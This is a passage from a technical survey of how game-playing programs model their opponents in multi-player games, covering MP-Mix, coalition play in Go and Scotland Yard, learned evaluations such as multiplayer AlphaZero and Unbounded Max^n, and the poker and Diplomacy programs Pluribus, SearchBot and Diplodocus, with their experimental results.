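- If somebody else leads and the gap is at least T_o, it attacks the leader. It expects the opponents to maximise their own scores, but chooses its own moves to minimise the leader's.
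- Otherwise it uses max^n.

Let T_d be 10 and T_o be 20. If the root player has 60 points and the others have 45 and 40, the gap of 15 exceeds T_d, so the program uses the paranoid strategy. If an opponent has the 60 points and the root player has 45, the same gap is below T_o, so the program uses max^n. If that opponent reaches 70, the gap grows to 25 and the program attacks the opponent. A move that leads to (5, 1, 4) is normally better for Player 1 than one that leads to (3, 5, 2), but a program attacking Player 3 chooses the second because it leaves Player 3 with 2 points instead of 4.

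The program ignores how far the other players are behind the top two. If two opponents have 60 and 58 points and the root player has 20, the program still uses max^n, because those opponents may weaken each other without the root player's help.

Zuckerman and colleagues ran Hearts tournaments that lasted until one player had 100 penalty points. Each program sampled possible deals of the hidden cards and searched them six plies deep. Three seats always held two paranoid programs and one max^n program, and the fourth held a different program in each set of 800 tournaments. A paranoid program in the fourth seat finished 11 percentage points behind the best of the other three, and a max^n program finished 5 behind. MP-Mix with T_d at 25 and no attacks finished 6 ahead.

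Attacking the leader had mixed results. Another experiment put one program against three max^n opponents for 500 tournaments, so an equal share would be 25%:

| Program in the fourth seat | Tournaments won |
|---|---|
| MP-Mix, defends and attacks | 32% |
| MP-Mix, defends only | 28% |
| Max^n | 23% |
| Paranoid search | 20% |
| MP-Mix, attacks only | 16% |

A program that only attacked did worst, because each attack put it at a disadvantage while the two players it wasn't attacking benefited. Attacks seem to have helped the program that also defended its own lead, but the difference between 28% and 32% could be due to chance over 500 tournaments.

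The gains were larger in Risk, a board game in which players conquer territories on a world map. The programs considered only the three most promising plans of attack at each turn. In six-player games with two copies of each program, the MP-Mix pair won 43% of 750 games with T_d at 10, compared with 30% for the paranoid pair and 27% for the max^n pair. A single MP-Mix program that could also attack won 27% of games against five different opponents, three of them scripted. The strongest scripted program won 20%.

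Zuckerman and colleagues explain the difference between the games by how often a player can affect an opponent's score. They sampled positions and counted those in which the choice of move changed the evaluation of at least one opponent. With a one-ply search, they found this in 4% of Hearts positions and 83% of Risk positions. Deeper searches raised the figure for Hearts, but never above 40%. Two games are too few to establish the pattern, though it makes sense that an assumption about attacks matters more in games where players can easily attack each other.

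In the first Hearts experiment and the first Risk experiment, no program deliberately attacked the leader. MP-Mix still gained from switching to the paranoid strategy, which assumes that all opponents have formed a coalition against the player. This is probably because a player with a clear lead has little to gain from taking risks, so cautious moves are good even if the assumption behind them is wrong.

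### Alliances in three-player Go

MCTS can also change its assumption about opponents in the playouts, without changing the tree. Cazenave tried this in *Multiplayer Go*, on a 9×9 board with three colours of stones. Each player scored a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point surrounded only by their colour. Cazenave had first counted only wins, but programs that rated all their moves as losing kept passing, which made them kingmakers, so he had the programs maximise their points instead.

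The basic program used the max^n rule in the tree and 1,000 playouts per move. Its paranoid version kept that rule but changed how the two opponents played in playouts. The opponents no longer filled empty points surrounded by each other's stones unless some of those stones were about to be captured, so their groups survived more often. MCTS-paranoid instead changes the opponents' choices inside the tree.

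With three basic programs, Black, White and Red averaged 27.9, 26.7 and 26.3 points over 200 games. When Black used paranoid playouts, the averages were 31.7, 26.9 and 22.4. When Black and White both used them, Red averaged 22.7. The paranoid playouts therefore helped even though the opponents were not allies, but Cazenave didn't test every program in every seat.

He then let Black and White form alliances against a paranoid Red:

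| How Black and White cooperate | Black | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed alliance, each counts its own points | 28.7 | 25.1 | 24.6 |
| Fixed alliance, each also counts shared territory | 30.8 | 29.9 | 6.9 |
| Fixed alliance, each counts shared territory and both colours of stones | 34.4 | 33.1 | 1.6 |
| Each picks the partner that promises the best result | 18.1 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Each picks a partner only if the choice looks mutual | 19.9 | 16.7 | 43.0 |

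The scoring in the second and third rows applied only inside the playouts, and the real games used the normal score. A fixed alliance achieved little while each member counted only its own points. Once the members valued territory they held together, they nearly wiped Red out, even when Red assumed they were allied against it.

In the fourth row, the program built one tree for each possible partner and one for playing alone, with 1,000 playouts in each. It played the move from the tree with the best average. Cooperation nearly always looks good if the partner is certain to cooperate, so the program kept relying on help it didn't get. It lost heavily despite using three times as many playouts as Red. Checking whether the partner should also want the alliance didn't solve the problem, because the check was still a guess about another program's reasoning.

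Programs of this kind cooperated successfully when they could recognise each other. When they counted shared territory, they held Red to 10.3 points. But one ally could also exploit the other. In one set of games, Black counted shared territory, while White counted both shared territory and shared stones. White left their common territory alone, but Black kept taking it and finished with 65.0 points, compared with 8.0 for White and 4.8 for Red.

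Nijssen tested assumptions in playouts more directly. In Chinese Checkers and Focus, with three and four players, each simulated player chose its moves with a two-ply search. These searches used the max^n, paranoid or best-reply rule, while the tree above them always used max^n. With 5,000 playouts per move, paranoid playouts won between 48% and 52% of games against max^n playouts, so the assumption made almost no difference. With five seconds per move, they won between 52% and 64%. Alpha-beta pruning works in these paranoid searches and let the program complete nearly twice as many playouts per second. Best-reply playouts were the strongest when the number of playouts was equal, but they were slower and lost to paranoid playouts at five seconds per move.

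### A real coalition in Scotland Yard

In the board game Scotland Yard, five detectives hunt a fugitive called Mister X through a network of 199 locations. The detectives all win if any of them lands on his location, so the rules make them a coalition and nobody has to guess whether one exists. Mister X moves in secret and reveals his location only in rounds 3, 8, 13, 18 and 24, though the detectives always see what kind of transport he has used.

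In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for the Hide-and-Seek Game Scotland Yard*, Nijssen and Winands used MCTS to play the detectives. Each simulation chose one of Mister X's possible locations and assumed he was there. At first, a playout in which any detective captured him counted as a full win for all of them. With this scoring, the detectives tended to rely on one another, and those far from the action often made no effort to join the chase.

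Nijssen and Winands corrected this with coalition reduction. A playout still scores 1 if the detective choosing the move makes the capture, but only 1 − r if a colleague does. If r is 0.1, a colleague's capture scores 0.9, so the detective still prefers it to an escape. If r is 1, it scores 0 and the detectives no longer play as a coalition.

In the next table, Mister X was also an MCTS program, with the same number of playouts as the detectives. The detectives gave more weight to locations at distances where Mister X had often been in earlier games. Each percentage comes from 1,000 games and has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

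| Playouts per move | Detectives win, r = 0 | Best r tested | Detectives win, best r | Detectives win, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.5% | 0.4 | 55.6% | 26.0% |
| 2,500 | 48.3% | 0.2 | 64.5% | 24.3% |
| 10,000 | 67.7% | 0.1 | 76.2% | 23.1% |
| 100,000 | 77.4% | 0.1 | 83.4% | 27.6% |

A small reward for personal success helped at every budget, but purely selfish detectives were always worse than fully cooperative ones. The best r was higher when the detectives had fewer playouts. Nijssen suggests that they then have too little time to plan together. Another possible reason is that another detective captures Mister X in many playouts whatever the root player does, so all the root player's moves earn similar averages. Extra credit for the root player's own captures would then separate the moves sooner, which matters most when playouts are scarce.

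Leaving the other detectives out of the search helped expectimax but hurt MCTS. Expectimax is a form of minimax that averages over Mister X's possible locations. Expectimax detectives won 5.2% of games when they searched their colleagues' moves and 40.6% when they ignored them, because ignoring them let each detective look further ahead. The same change cut the MCTS detectives' win rate from 63.6% to 34.3%, because their playouts already reached far ahead and they gained little to make up for the lost cooperation.

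With one second per move and all the improvements in place, the programs for the two sides produced these results:

| Detectives | Games won against an MCTS Mister X | Games won against a paranoid Mister X |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 81.2% | 94.9% |
| Expectimax | 45.0% | 76.2% |

For Mister X the paranoid assumption is correct, since all five opponents are trying to catch him. Yet he escaped the MCTS detectives in only 5.1% of games when he used paranoid search, compared with 18.8% when he used MCTS. With six players, alpha-beta pruning saves so little computation that the search stays shallow, and the correct assumption could not make up for that. Paranoid search also assumed that the detectives knew where Mister X was, which may have made him too cautious.

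Nijssen and Winands also played 50 games by hand between MCTS and a commercial Nintendo DS program for Scotland Yard that reviewers considered strong. MCTS won 23 of its 25 games as the detectives and 11 of its 25 as Mister X.

### Predicted opponents in Pommerman

The Pommerman program of Weil and colleagues relies most on predictions. Its single-player version explores only the root player's moves and predicts one move for each opponent. Its two-player version also explores the moves of whichever opponent is nearest. Both versions play the free-for-all game, in which nobody has a partner.

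Both versions replaced playouts with a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests which moves to explore, for the nearest opponent as well as the root player. Weil and colleagues trained it on a million positions from games between copies of a scripted program. They predicted the opponents' moves by either running the same script or using the network.

The actual opponents were three copies of the script, so a player of equal strength would win about 25% of the games. With 1,000 simulations per move, the results were:

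| Version | Source of predictions | Won | Drawn or unfinished | Lost | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player | Script | 78% | 7% | 15% | 35 ms |
| Single-player | Network | 76% | 10% | 14% | 267 ms |
| Two-player | Script | 91% | 6% | 3% | 37 ms |
| Two-player | Network | 92% | 6% | 2% | 165 ms |

The single-player version looked about 18 steps ahead and the two-player version about 12. Given enough simulations, considering several moves by the nearest opponent therefore helped more than looking six steps further ahead. With fewer than about 250 simulations, the single-player version won more often.

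The network's predictions of the opponents' moves were about as useful as the script's, even though the opponents were running that same script. But the network took far longer, and Pommerman allows only 100 milliseconds per move. Weil and colleagues attribute much of the delay to their implementation, which evaluated these predictions one at a time instead of in batches.

Bad predictions harmed the two-player version most. With an untrained network, it won far fewer games than the single-player version. The network suggested poor moves for the nearest opponent, so the program took risks that relied on mistakes the real opponent didn't make.

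A similar problem appeared when Weil and colleagues continued the training with games that the program had played against the script. The single-player version improved from about 80% to 90%, mostly by learning to stand still, dodge bombs and wait for the scripted players to blow themselves up. The same kind of training made the two-player version worse. As its network learned to wait, it predicted that the nearest opponent would wait too, but the real opponent kept attacking.

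The program can also do worse when it assumes its opponents are stronger than they are. In the official version of Pommerman, the scripted players behave slightly differently. The program's single-player version again won 78% of its games there, but its two-player version fell from 91% to 66%, while its draws rose from 6% to 32%. It still lost only about 2% of games. Weil and colleagues suspect that the two-player version overestimated these opponents and played too defensively.

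All of these tests used scripted opponents similar to those in the training data. In early trials of the team version, the program did well against pairs of scripted players but struggled against entries from previous Pommerman competitions.

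## Experiments with learned evaluation functions

Programmers turned to MCTS partly because it needs only the rules of a game, not an evaluation function. A neural network that learns to evaluate positions removes much of this advantage, because max^n and paranoid search can use the same network.

### Replacing playouts with a score vector

With a learned evaluation function, MCTS needs no playouts. A neural network estimates every player's score from each new position, and the program backs up this vector of estimates instead of a playout result.

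If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the network estimates that Players 1, 2 and 3 will win with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, its output is (0.2, −0.5, −0.7). The program adds 0.2 to the total for the move that Player 1 chose on the way to this position, −0.5 to the total for Player 2's move, and −0.7 to the total for Player 3's. The network's output is much less noisy than the result of a single playout. But playout noise averages out, whereas if the network's estimate for a position is wrong, it is wrong in the same way every time.

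### Multiplayer AlphaZero

*Multiplayer AlphaZero* (Petosa and Balch, 2019) was an early test of this idea. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its network outputs one number for the player to move, and the search reverses the sign for the opponent. Petosa and Balch replaced that number with a score vector, which turns the search into MCTS-max^n with a network in place of playouts.

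AlphaZero's network also outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability p of being the right choice. The usual selection formula becomes:

v = x + C · p · √n_parent / (1 + n_child)

After 100 visits to a position, with C = 1, an untried move gets a bonus of 5 if its probability is 0.5, but only 0.1 if its probability is 0.01. The search can therefore ignore moves that the network considers bad, while UCT tries every move at least once. (Petosa and Balch print the formula without the square root.)

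The network learns from the program's own games. For each position in a finished game, the program stores the share of visits each move received and the final score vector, then adjusts the network to predict both. The score error is the squared difference between the predicted and final scores, averaged over all players. If Player 1 wins after the prediction above, the differences are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the error is about 0.33.

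Petosa and Balch trained on a single desktop computer for about 18 hours per game, so they chose small three-player games. Tic-Tac-Mo is noughts and crosses on a 3x5 board. Connect 3x3 is Connect 4 on the usual board, except that three in a row wins.

AlphaZero ran 50 simulations per move against two copies of ordinary MCTS, which ran more simulations with each successive match. In Tic-Tac-Mo it never lost a match, and it played at least as well as MCTS with 3,000 simulations. In Connect 3x3 it also tied or beat every opponent, but less consistently. In one case, ordinary MCTS with 50 simulations did better than AlphaZero against the same opponents.

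Each match had only six games, so the individual results are unreliable. The experiments also compared only two ways of evaluating positions within MCTS, so they don't show whether max^n or paranoid search would have made better use of the same network.

### Later tests

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 5×5 Multiplayer Go* (Driss, Arjonilla and colleagues, 2024) compared AlphaZero with Descent, which uses a different kind of search. Descent follows the most promising line to the end of the game, using estimated scores but no policy. Each program was trained for 120 hours on three-player Go. The table shows Black's average points over 500 games on the 25-point board, with the same program playing both White and Red.

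| Black | Against UCT | Against AlphaZero | Against Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 16.2 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| Descent | 12.7 | 12.1 | 11.9 |

AlphaZero took more points from the weak opponents, but Descent was harder to beat. When each played one seat against two UCT programs, AlphaZero scored more as Black, while Descent scored more as White. The programs differed in both training and search, so the result can't be attributed to either difference alone. AlphaZero had stopped improving after about 60 hours, while Descent was still improving at 120.

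In *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) got better results in games with simultaneous moves by replacing AlphaZero's MCTS with a fixed-depth search. They argue that MCTS searches deeply by concentrating on promising moves, which helps little when the best move depends on what the other players do at the same time.

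They also found that because AlphaZero had trained against itself, its evaluations were based on opponents playing well. In four-player Battlesnake, where snakes compete for space on a grid, it finished behind Albatross, a program that estimates during the game how well each opponent plays. A learned evaluation can therefore contain its own assumption about the opponents, whatever rule the search uses.

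In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) gave a network extra outputs that predict each player's chance of winning and final rank in Skyjo, a card game for two to eight players. The network's inputs also include the number of players and which player's prospects to estimate. At its best, the program won 75.3% of 1,000 games against a version without these additions. But Haile tested only the two-player game, so it is unclear how well the method works with more opponents.

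### Unbounded Max^n

Cohen-Solal ran the largest comparison of search methods with learned evaluations. It included his own Unbounded Max^n, a multi-player version of the search in Athénan, a program that won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad over six years. An earlier form appeared in *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Game Algorithms* (2021).

Like MCTS, Unbounded Max^n grows an uneven tree and can stop at any time. At each position, it follows the move with the highest current value for the player to move. When it reaches a position that it hasn't expanded, it evaluates all the positions one move later. It then goes back to the root, replacing the value of each position on the path with the score vector of the move that the player to move there would now choose.

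Suppose three players share 10 points, and the network gives Player 1's moves A and B values of (5, 3, 2) and (4, 4, 2). The program expands A, and the network values Player 2's two replies at (3, 5, 2) and (6, 2, 2). Player 2 would choose the first, so A is now worth 3 to Player 1, and the program expands B next. With the same three evaluations for A, MCTS would average Player 1's scores of 5, 3 and 6 and still rank A above B.

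Replacing values this way avoids the slow averaging of MCTS but makes the search sensitive to a single bad estimate. Cohen-Solal's remedy, a rule called safe decision, applies only to the final choice of move. The program plays the move it selected most often during the search, even if another move now has a higher value.

If B was selected 900 times and A 100 times, and the last evaluation lowers B's value just below A's, the program still plays B. That is sensible if the last evaluation was wrong, but a mistake if B has a real refutation. A proven win or loss overrides the count.

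### Eight games and their scoring scale

Five of Cohen-Solal's eight games are new versions of two-player games:

- Quadamazons has four players, who move pieces like chess queens and block squares.
- Quadrothello and Triinversion are versions of Othello for four and three players.
- Threehex and Separed Teamhex are versions of Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Separed Teamhex has two teams of two, but one player can also win alone.

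The others are Blokus, Three-Player Hex and Hey, That's My Fish!, in which penguins collect ice tiles that disappear after use.

For each game, Cohen-Solal trained 30 networks for 10 days each, using about six and a half years of processor time in all. The program under test took one seat, and max^n programs with other networks took the rest. Each of the tested program's 30 networks played 30 groups of opponents from every seat, for a total of 2,700 matches in a three-player game and 3,600 in a four-player game. All programs had 10 seconds per move.

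A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the results below are averages multiplied by 100. In an N-player game without draws, a player as strong as the others wins one game in N on average, so its expected score is 100 · (2 − N) / N. This is about −33 with three players and −50 with four, so a player can have a negative score and still be stronger than its opponents.

The max^n column shows the expected score more precisely, because there the tested program used the same search as its opponents. In Three-Player Hex that score is only −4, because a game is drawn when nobody can connect their sides. A score of −4 means that about seven in eight games were drawn. In Separed Teamhex the score is −13 because two allies can win together.

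| Game | Players | Max^n | Safe Unbounded Max^n | Paranoid search | BRS+ | MCTS, learned evaluation | MCTS, playouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadamazons | 4 | −45 | −40 | −39 | −37 | −56 | −11 |
| Blokus | 4 | −47 | −45 | −37 | −42 | −76 | −99 |
| Quadrothello | 4 | −48 | −12 | −81 | −81 | −64 | −100 |
| Separed Teamhex | 4 | −13 | −10 | −9 | −12 | −36 | −88 |
| Hey, That's My Fish! | 3 | −28 | 6 | −25 | −15 | −42 | −87 |
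| Three-Player Hex | 3 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −7 | 1 |
| Triinversion | 3 | −33 | 5 | −36 | −29 | −57 | −84 |
| Threehex | 3 | −32 | −24 | −24 | −24 | −45 | −94 |
| Mean | – | −32.7 | −16.5 | −33.5 | −32.6 | −49.8 | −71.3 |

The margins of error are at most four points for a single game and about one point for the means. The MCTS columns show each version with the value of the constant C that gave it the best mean.

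Safe Unbounded Max^n had the best mean score and was clearly ahead in Quadrothello, Triinversion and Hey, That's My Fish! Its score of 5 in Triinversion corresponds to winning about 52% of games, compared with a third for an equally strong player.

Most of this lead came from safe decision. Unbounded Max^n builds the tree in the same way with or without it, but without it the program averaged −31.1, hardly better than ordinary max^n. The fixed-depth programs had no similar protection against a bad evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show that best-first search is much better by itself.

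### The best assumption varies by game

Max^n, paranoid search and BRS+ had almost the same mean score, but their results varied widely between games. In Blokus, paranoid search scored −37, the best result of any method, winning about 31% of games. In Quadrothello, it scored −81 and won about 9.5%, far below the 25% expected of a player as strong as its opponents.

The rules of Quadrothello may explain part of this. Each player can place pieces on only one half of the board. The players with the top and bottom halves never compete for the same square, although their captures can affect each other indirectly, so the paranoid assumption will often be wrong. BRS+, which also assumes hostile replies, scored −81 as well. But Quadamazons also restricts players to zones, and both methods did slightly better than max^n there.

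The ranking also differs from the older tournaments, where paranoid search easily beat max^n in Rolit, another version of Othello. Cohen-Solal designed Quadrothello to be less chaotic than Rolit, so that players could plan further ahead. Paranoid search in the older tournaments also used a different evaluation function, so the rules may not be the only reason for the difference.

Another way to search deeper is k-best pruning, which considers only the k moves that look best in advance. With k = 4, max^n improved from −28 to −8 in Hey, That's My Fish! and from −48 to −33 in Quadrothello, but fell from −47 to −61 in Blokus. The best single value for all the games was k = 6, which gave a mean score of −30.4, only about two points better than max^n without pruning.

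As in the older tournaments, the choice of opponents favoured the max^n assumption, since every opponent was a max^n program. Athénan also trained the networks with a search based on max^n, so paranoid search and BRS+ used evaluations learned from games played under a different assumption. This makes their good results in some games more impressive. The tested programs never played one another, so a better score shows only that a program did better against max^n.

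### Why MCTS did poorly with the same networks

MCTS scored lower than ordinary max^n in every game when it used the learned evaluation. Some of the difference came from batching, in which a graphics processor evaluates many positions at once. The other programs in the table used Cohen-Solal's batching method, which doesn't work with MCTS.

Batching improved results by an estimated 6%. Without it, Safe Unbounded Max^n averaged −21.9 and max^n averaged −35.2, both well ahead of MCTS at −49.8. Adding six points to the MCTS score would still leave it behind both.

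The lack of a learned policy may matter more. Cohen-Solal's MCTS used UCT without one, and Driss and colleagues' results suggest that a program with a policy can compete with a best-first search. The comparison therefore tests MCTS with a learned evaluation, but not the full AlphaZero method.

UCT may also have been poorly tuned. It needs values between 0 and 1, so Cohen-Solal rescaled the network's output using the highest and lowest values found in 24 hours of play. If the range in Quadrothello were 0 to 196 pieces, a difference of four pieces would become only 0.02. Even with the smallest exploration constant C he tried, about 0.18, after 100 visits to a position a move with 10 visits has a bonus 0.035 higher than a move with 20, so the program would choose it even if it were worth four pieces less.

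The results for different values of the constant C fit this explanation. Reducing C from 1.41 to 0.18 raised the score of MCTS from −79 to −64 in Quadrothello and from −58 to −42 in Hey, That's My Fish!. The smallest value tested was the best in both games, so an even smaller one might have raised the scores further. But in Blokus and Threehex, C made little difference, and MCTS was still far behind.

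### Where playouts beat the networks

Plain MCTS lost nearly every game in Blokus and Quadrothello but had the best result of any method in Quadamazons. Its score of −11 in Quadamazons means it won about 45% of games against three max^n programs. In Three-Player Hex, it matched the best of the other methods.

Cohen-Solal concludes that the learned evaluations for these two games were poor. The evidence is strongest in Quadamazons, where replacing playouts with the network reduced MCTS's win rate from about 45% to 22%. Since the opponents used similar networks, their mistakes may also explain some of plain MCTS's success.

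He recommends Safe Unbounded Max^n when a programmer has several days for training on a graphics processor, and plain MCTS when that is impossible or the training fails. In Three-Player Hex, though, frequent draws make it hard to tell good programs from bad ones, so the evidence for playouts comes mainly from Quadamazons.

### Results at one second per move

Cohen-Solal repeated the experiment with one second per move for every program, including the opponents:

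| Program | Batching | Mean, 10 s | Mean, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Unbounded Max^n | Yes | −16.5 | −21.1 |
| Max^n with the best k | Yes | −30.4 | −29.8 |
| Max^n | Yes | −32.7 | −33.1 |
| BRS+ | Yes | −32.6 | −37.4 |
| Paranoid search | Yes | −33.5 | −38.0 |
| Safe Unbounded Max^n | No | −21.9 | −37.9 |
| MCTS, learned evaluation | No | −49.8 | −45.6 |
| MCTS, playouts | No | −71.3 | −84.7 |

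The paper lists −14.5 for Safe Unbounded Max^n with batching at one second, but its results for the individual games average −21.1. The listed figure seems to have been swapped with the mean for the five games in which Cohen-Solal also tested ordinary best-reply search.

Paranoid search and BRS+ fell behind max^n at the shorter time limit. Cohen-Solal suggests that skipping moves saves less work in a shallow search, so it no longer makes up for a wrong assumption about the opponents.

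Plain MCTS also did worse at one second, as expected for a method that needs many playouts. In Quadamazons its score fell from −11 to −64, and it lost its lead. But MCTS with the learned evaluation scored slightly better at one second than at ten. Without batching, Safe Unbounded Max^n was 28 points ahead of it at ten seconds and only eight ahead at one second. With a learned evaluation, a small search budget was no longer the main weakness of MCTS, and its rivals gained more from the extra time.

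## Programs that played against people

Nearly all the matches so far were between programs, so they show how well an assumption predicts the play of other programs, but not of people, who may bluff, hold grudges or cooperate out of habit. The best-known results against people in games for three or more players come from poker and Diplomacy programs that did not use MCTS.

Unlike in the board games above, poker players hide their cards, and Diplomacy players all give their orders at the same time, after negotiating in the full version of the game. Ordinary MCTS assumes that players see the whole position and take turns, so the programmers had reasons to choose another method regardless of the number of players. No MCTS program played in these matches, so they show only that other methods can cope with several opponents.

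### Pluribus and six-player poker

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two hidden cards and bets over four rounds as shared cards appear. A player can give up the hand (fold), match the last bet (call), or increase it (raise). *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) presents Pluribus, a program for the six-player game.

Brown and Sandholm aimed for a program that beat professionals in practice rather than one that found an equilibrium, because an equilibrium guarantees nothing with more than two players.

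Pluribus first played against itself, starting with random moves. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It added these differences to a running total for each action, called regret, and chose actions with higher regret more often in later hands. To keep the problem manageable, it considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time and treated similar hands as identical. After eight days on one 64-core server, at a cost of about $144, it had a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint.

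During a match, Pluribus normally follows the blueprint in the first betting round and then searches for a better strategy for the current hand. The search stops at a limited depth, so it needs values for unfinished hands. When players have hidden information, a single value for each position can mislead the program. Brown and Sandholm's example is rock-paper-scissors where Player 1 chooses first, in secret. If the search stops there and assumes Player 2 will pick each option a third of the time, all three choices are worth zero to Player 1. The program may then always play rock and lose to an opponent who always plays paper.

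Pluribus avoids this by giving each player a choice of four strategies for the rest of the hand wherever the search stops. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. With all six players still in the hand, there are 4^6, or 4,096, combinations. The search looks for play that works against several kinds of opponent. Like max^n, it assumes that players act for their own benefit, but it doesn't rely on one prediction of how they will do so.

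Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five people at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. The professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. They used fixed aliases, so they could learn one another's habits, but Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents.

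After a statistical correction for part of the luck, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) puts the usual win rate of strong professionals at around 5, though not normally against a table of other elite players. The standard error was 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, so Pluribus was probably ahead (p = 0.028, one-tailed), but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

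In the second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which could not collude. Together they lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. Only Elias's loss was statistically significant.

Six-player hold'em is an easier test of multi-player skill than it appears. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reasoning* that most players fold early and a large share of hands become contests between two. They therefore used Liar's Poker, in which nobody folds. A player bids on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined, and the others must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone challenges, the bidder either collects one unit from each opponent or pays one unit to each.

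The program Solly picks its moves directly from a neural network trained by self-play, with no search. In a small version of the game with three digits per player, it played 100 hands against two people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street. It won 54% of the hands, but two of the three players win whenever a bid fails, so an average player would win about half. Its average gain of 0.17 units per hand is more informative, but the standard error was 0.15, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The match therefore doesn't show that Solly was better than its opponents, though it may have been as good.

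### Candidate orders in Diplomacy

Diplomacy's seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Units can support another player's units, so players need one another's help even though only one can win. In the no-press version, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

Diplomacy has too many joint moves for a program to search even one turn exhaustively. To reduce the number, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a neural network on 46,148 online games to imitate human players. Their program, SearchBot, considers only the sets of orders that the network rates as most likely for each player, usually five sets for each unit the player has.

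If every player has three units, and therefore 15 candidates, there are still 15^7, or about 171 million, combinations. SearchBot avoids examining them all by using regret matching, a simpler relative of the method in Pluribus. In each iteration, it draws one set of orders for every player, then checks how each player's 15 candidates would have done against the orders drawn for the other six. That takes 7 × 15 = 105 evaluations, so another player would add 15 evaluations instead of multiplying the work by 15.

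Suppose a player has two candidates, A and B, and starts by choosing each half the time. Against the first orders drawn for the others, A would score 0.20 and B 0.10. The average is 0.15, so A's regret becomes 0.05 and B's −0.05. The program ignores negative regrets, so it chooses A in the next iteration. This time A would score 0.10 and B 0.30. Because the program chose A, this adds nothing to A's regret and 0.20 to B's. The regrets are now 0.05 and 0.15, so the program next chooses A with probability 25% and B with probability 75%. SearchBot runs between 256 and 4,096 such iterations, with refinements that speed up convergence.

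SearchBot scores a combination of orders by continuing the game, usually for two or three turns, with the imitation network playing for everyone, and then using a learned estimate of the final scores. Regret matching isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium with seven players, but Gray and colleagues found that it came close to one within the reduced, single-turn game.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website. It scored 26.6% on average, with a standard error of 3.2 points, while an average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players.

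Two of the world's best players each played alone against six copies of a program to look for weaknesses. Over 35 games per program, they averaged 39.1% against an older imitation program, 22.5% against the new imitation network without search, and 5.7% against SearchBot. The samples are small, but searching a single turn made the program much harder to beat.

Gray and colleagues also tested BRBot, a program that commits to one prediction. It assumes that all its opponents will play like the imitation network and chooses the best reply. Against six copies of that network, where the assumption was correct, BRBot scored 69.3%, compared with 52.7% for SearchBot. But one BRBot scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots. As in the Spades experiments, an exact prediction helped most when it was right and did harm when it was wrong.

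### Expectations learned only from self-play

SearchBot learned from human games what to expect of other players. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned without human games by playing against itself. Its training resembled AlphaZero's but used regret matching over one turn in place of MCTS.

DORA first learned a two-player version of Diplomacy, with France against Austria on the full map. It played 26 games against top players of this version and scored 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck. The huge number of possible orders therefore did not in itself prevent strong play.

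In the seven-player game, a program's score depended on its opponents. The table shows the average score of one program in games against six copies of another. The third program also trained through self-play, but it started from networks that imitated people and took its candidate orders from human play throughout training.

| Single program | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
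| SearchBot | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% |
| Self-play started from human games | 36.3% | 3.2% |

The two figures for DORA against DORA come from programs trained separately by the same method. Even they couldn't play well with each other.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the different ways players can cooperate. Suppose two players want to attack a third. Either can attack while the other supports, and both arrangements work equally well. If both attack or both support, the plan fails. Programs that train together can settle on one arrangement, but a newcomer used to the other will keep failing to coordinate with them. More self-play doesn't correct this, because the program already does well among copies of itself.

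### Predictions close to human play

Self-play can drift away from human habits. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe Diplodocus, a program that penalises this drift. Like Shafiei and colleagues, they consider MCTS unsound for games with simultaneous moves.

Diplodocus predicts that players want a high score but also tend to play as people usually do. After many iterations, the probability that a player chooses a set of orders is roughly proportional to:

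h · e^(Q/λ)

Here h is the probability that the imitation network gives to those orders, Q is their average score in the search, and λ sets how closely the player follows human habits. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, but A scores 0.20 and B 0.25. The program then expects B about 15% of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 94% of the time with λ = 0.01.

Since people differ, the program randomly draws each player's λ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1 in every iteration. It chooses its own orders with the lowest value, so it models the others as fairly human players while mostly maximizing its own score. On the first turn, it uses higher values so that its openings look more human.

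Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one program, and the people knew a program was present but not which player it was. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the standard errors are three to four points.

| Program | What it learned to expect of others | Average score | Rank |
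|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human habits, with a moderate or strong pull | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human habits, with a very weak or strong pull | 26% | 3 |
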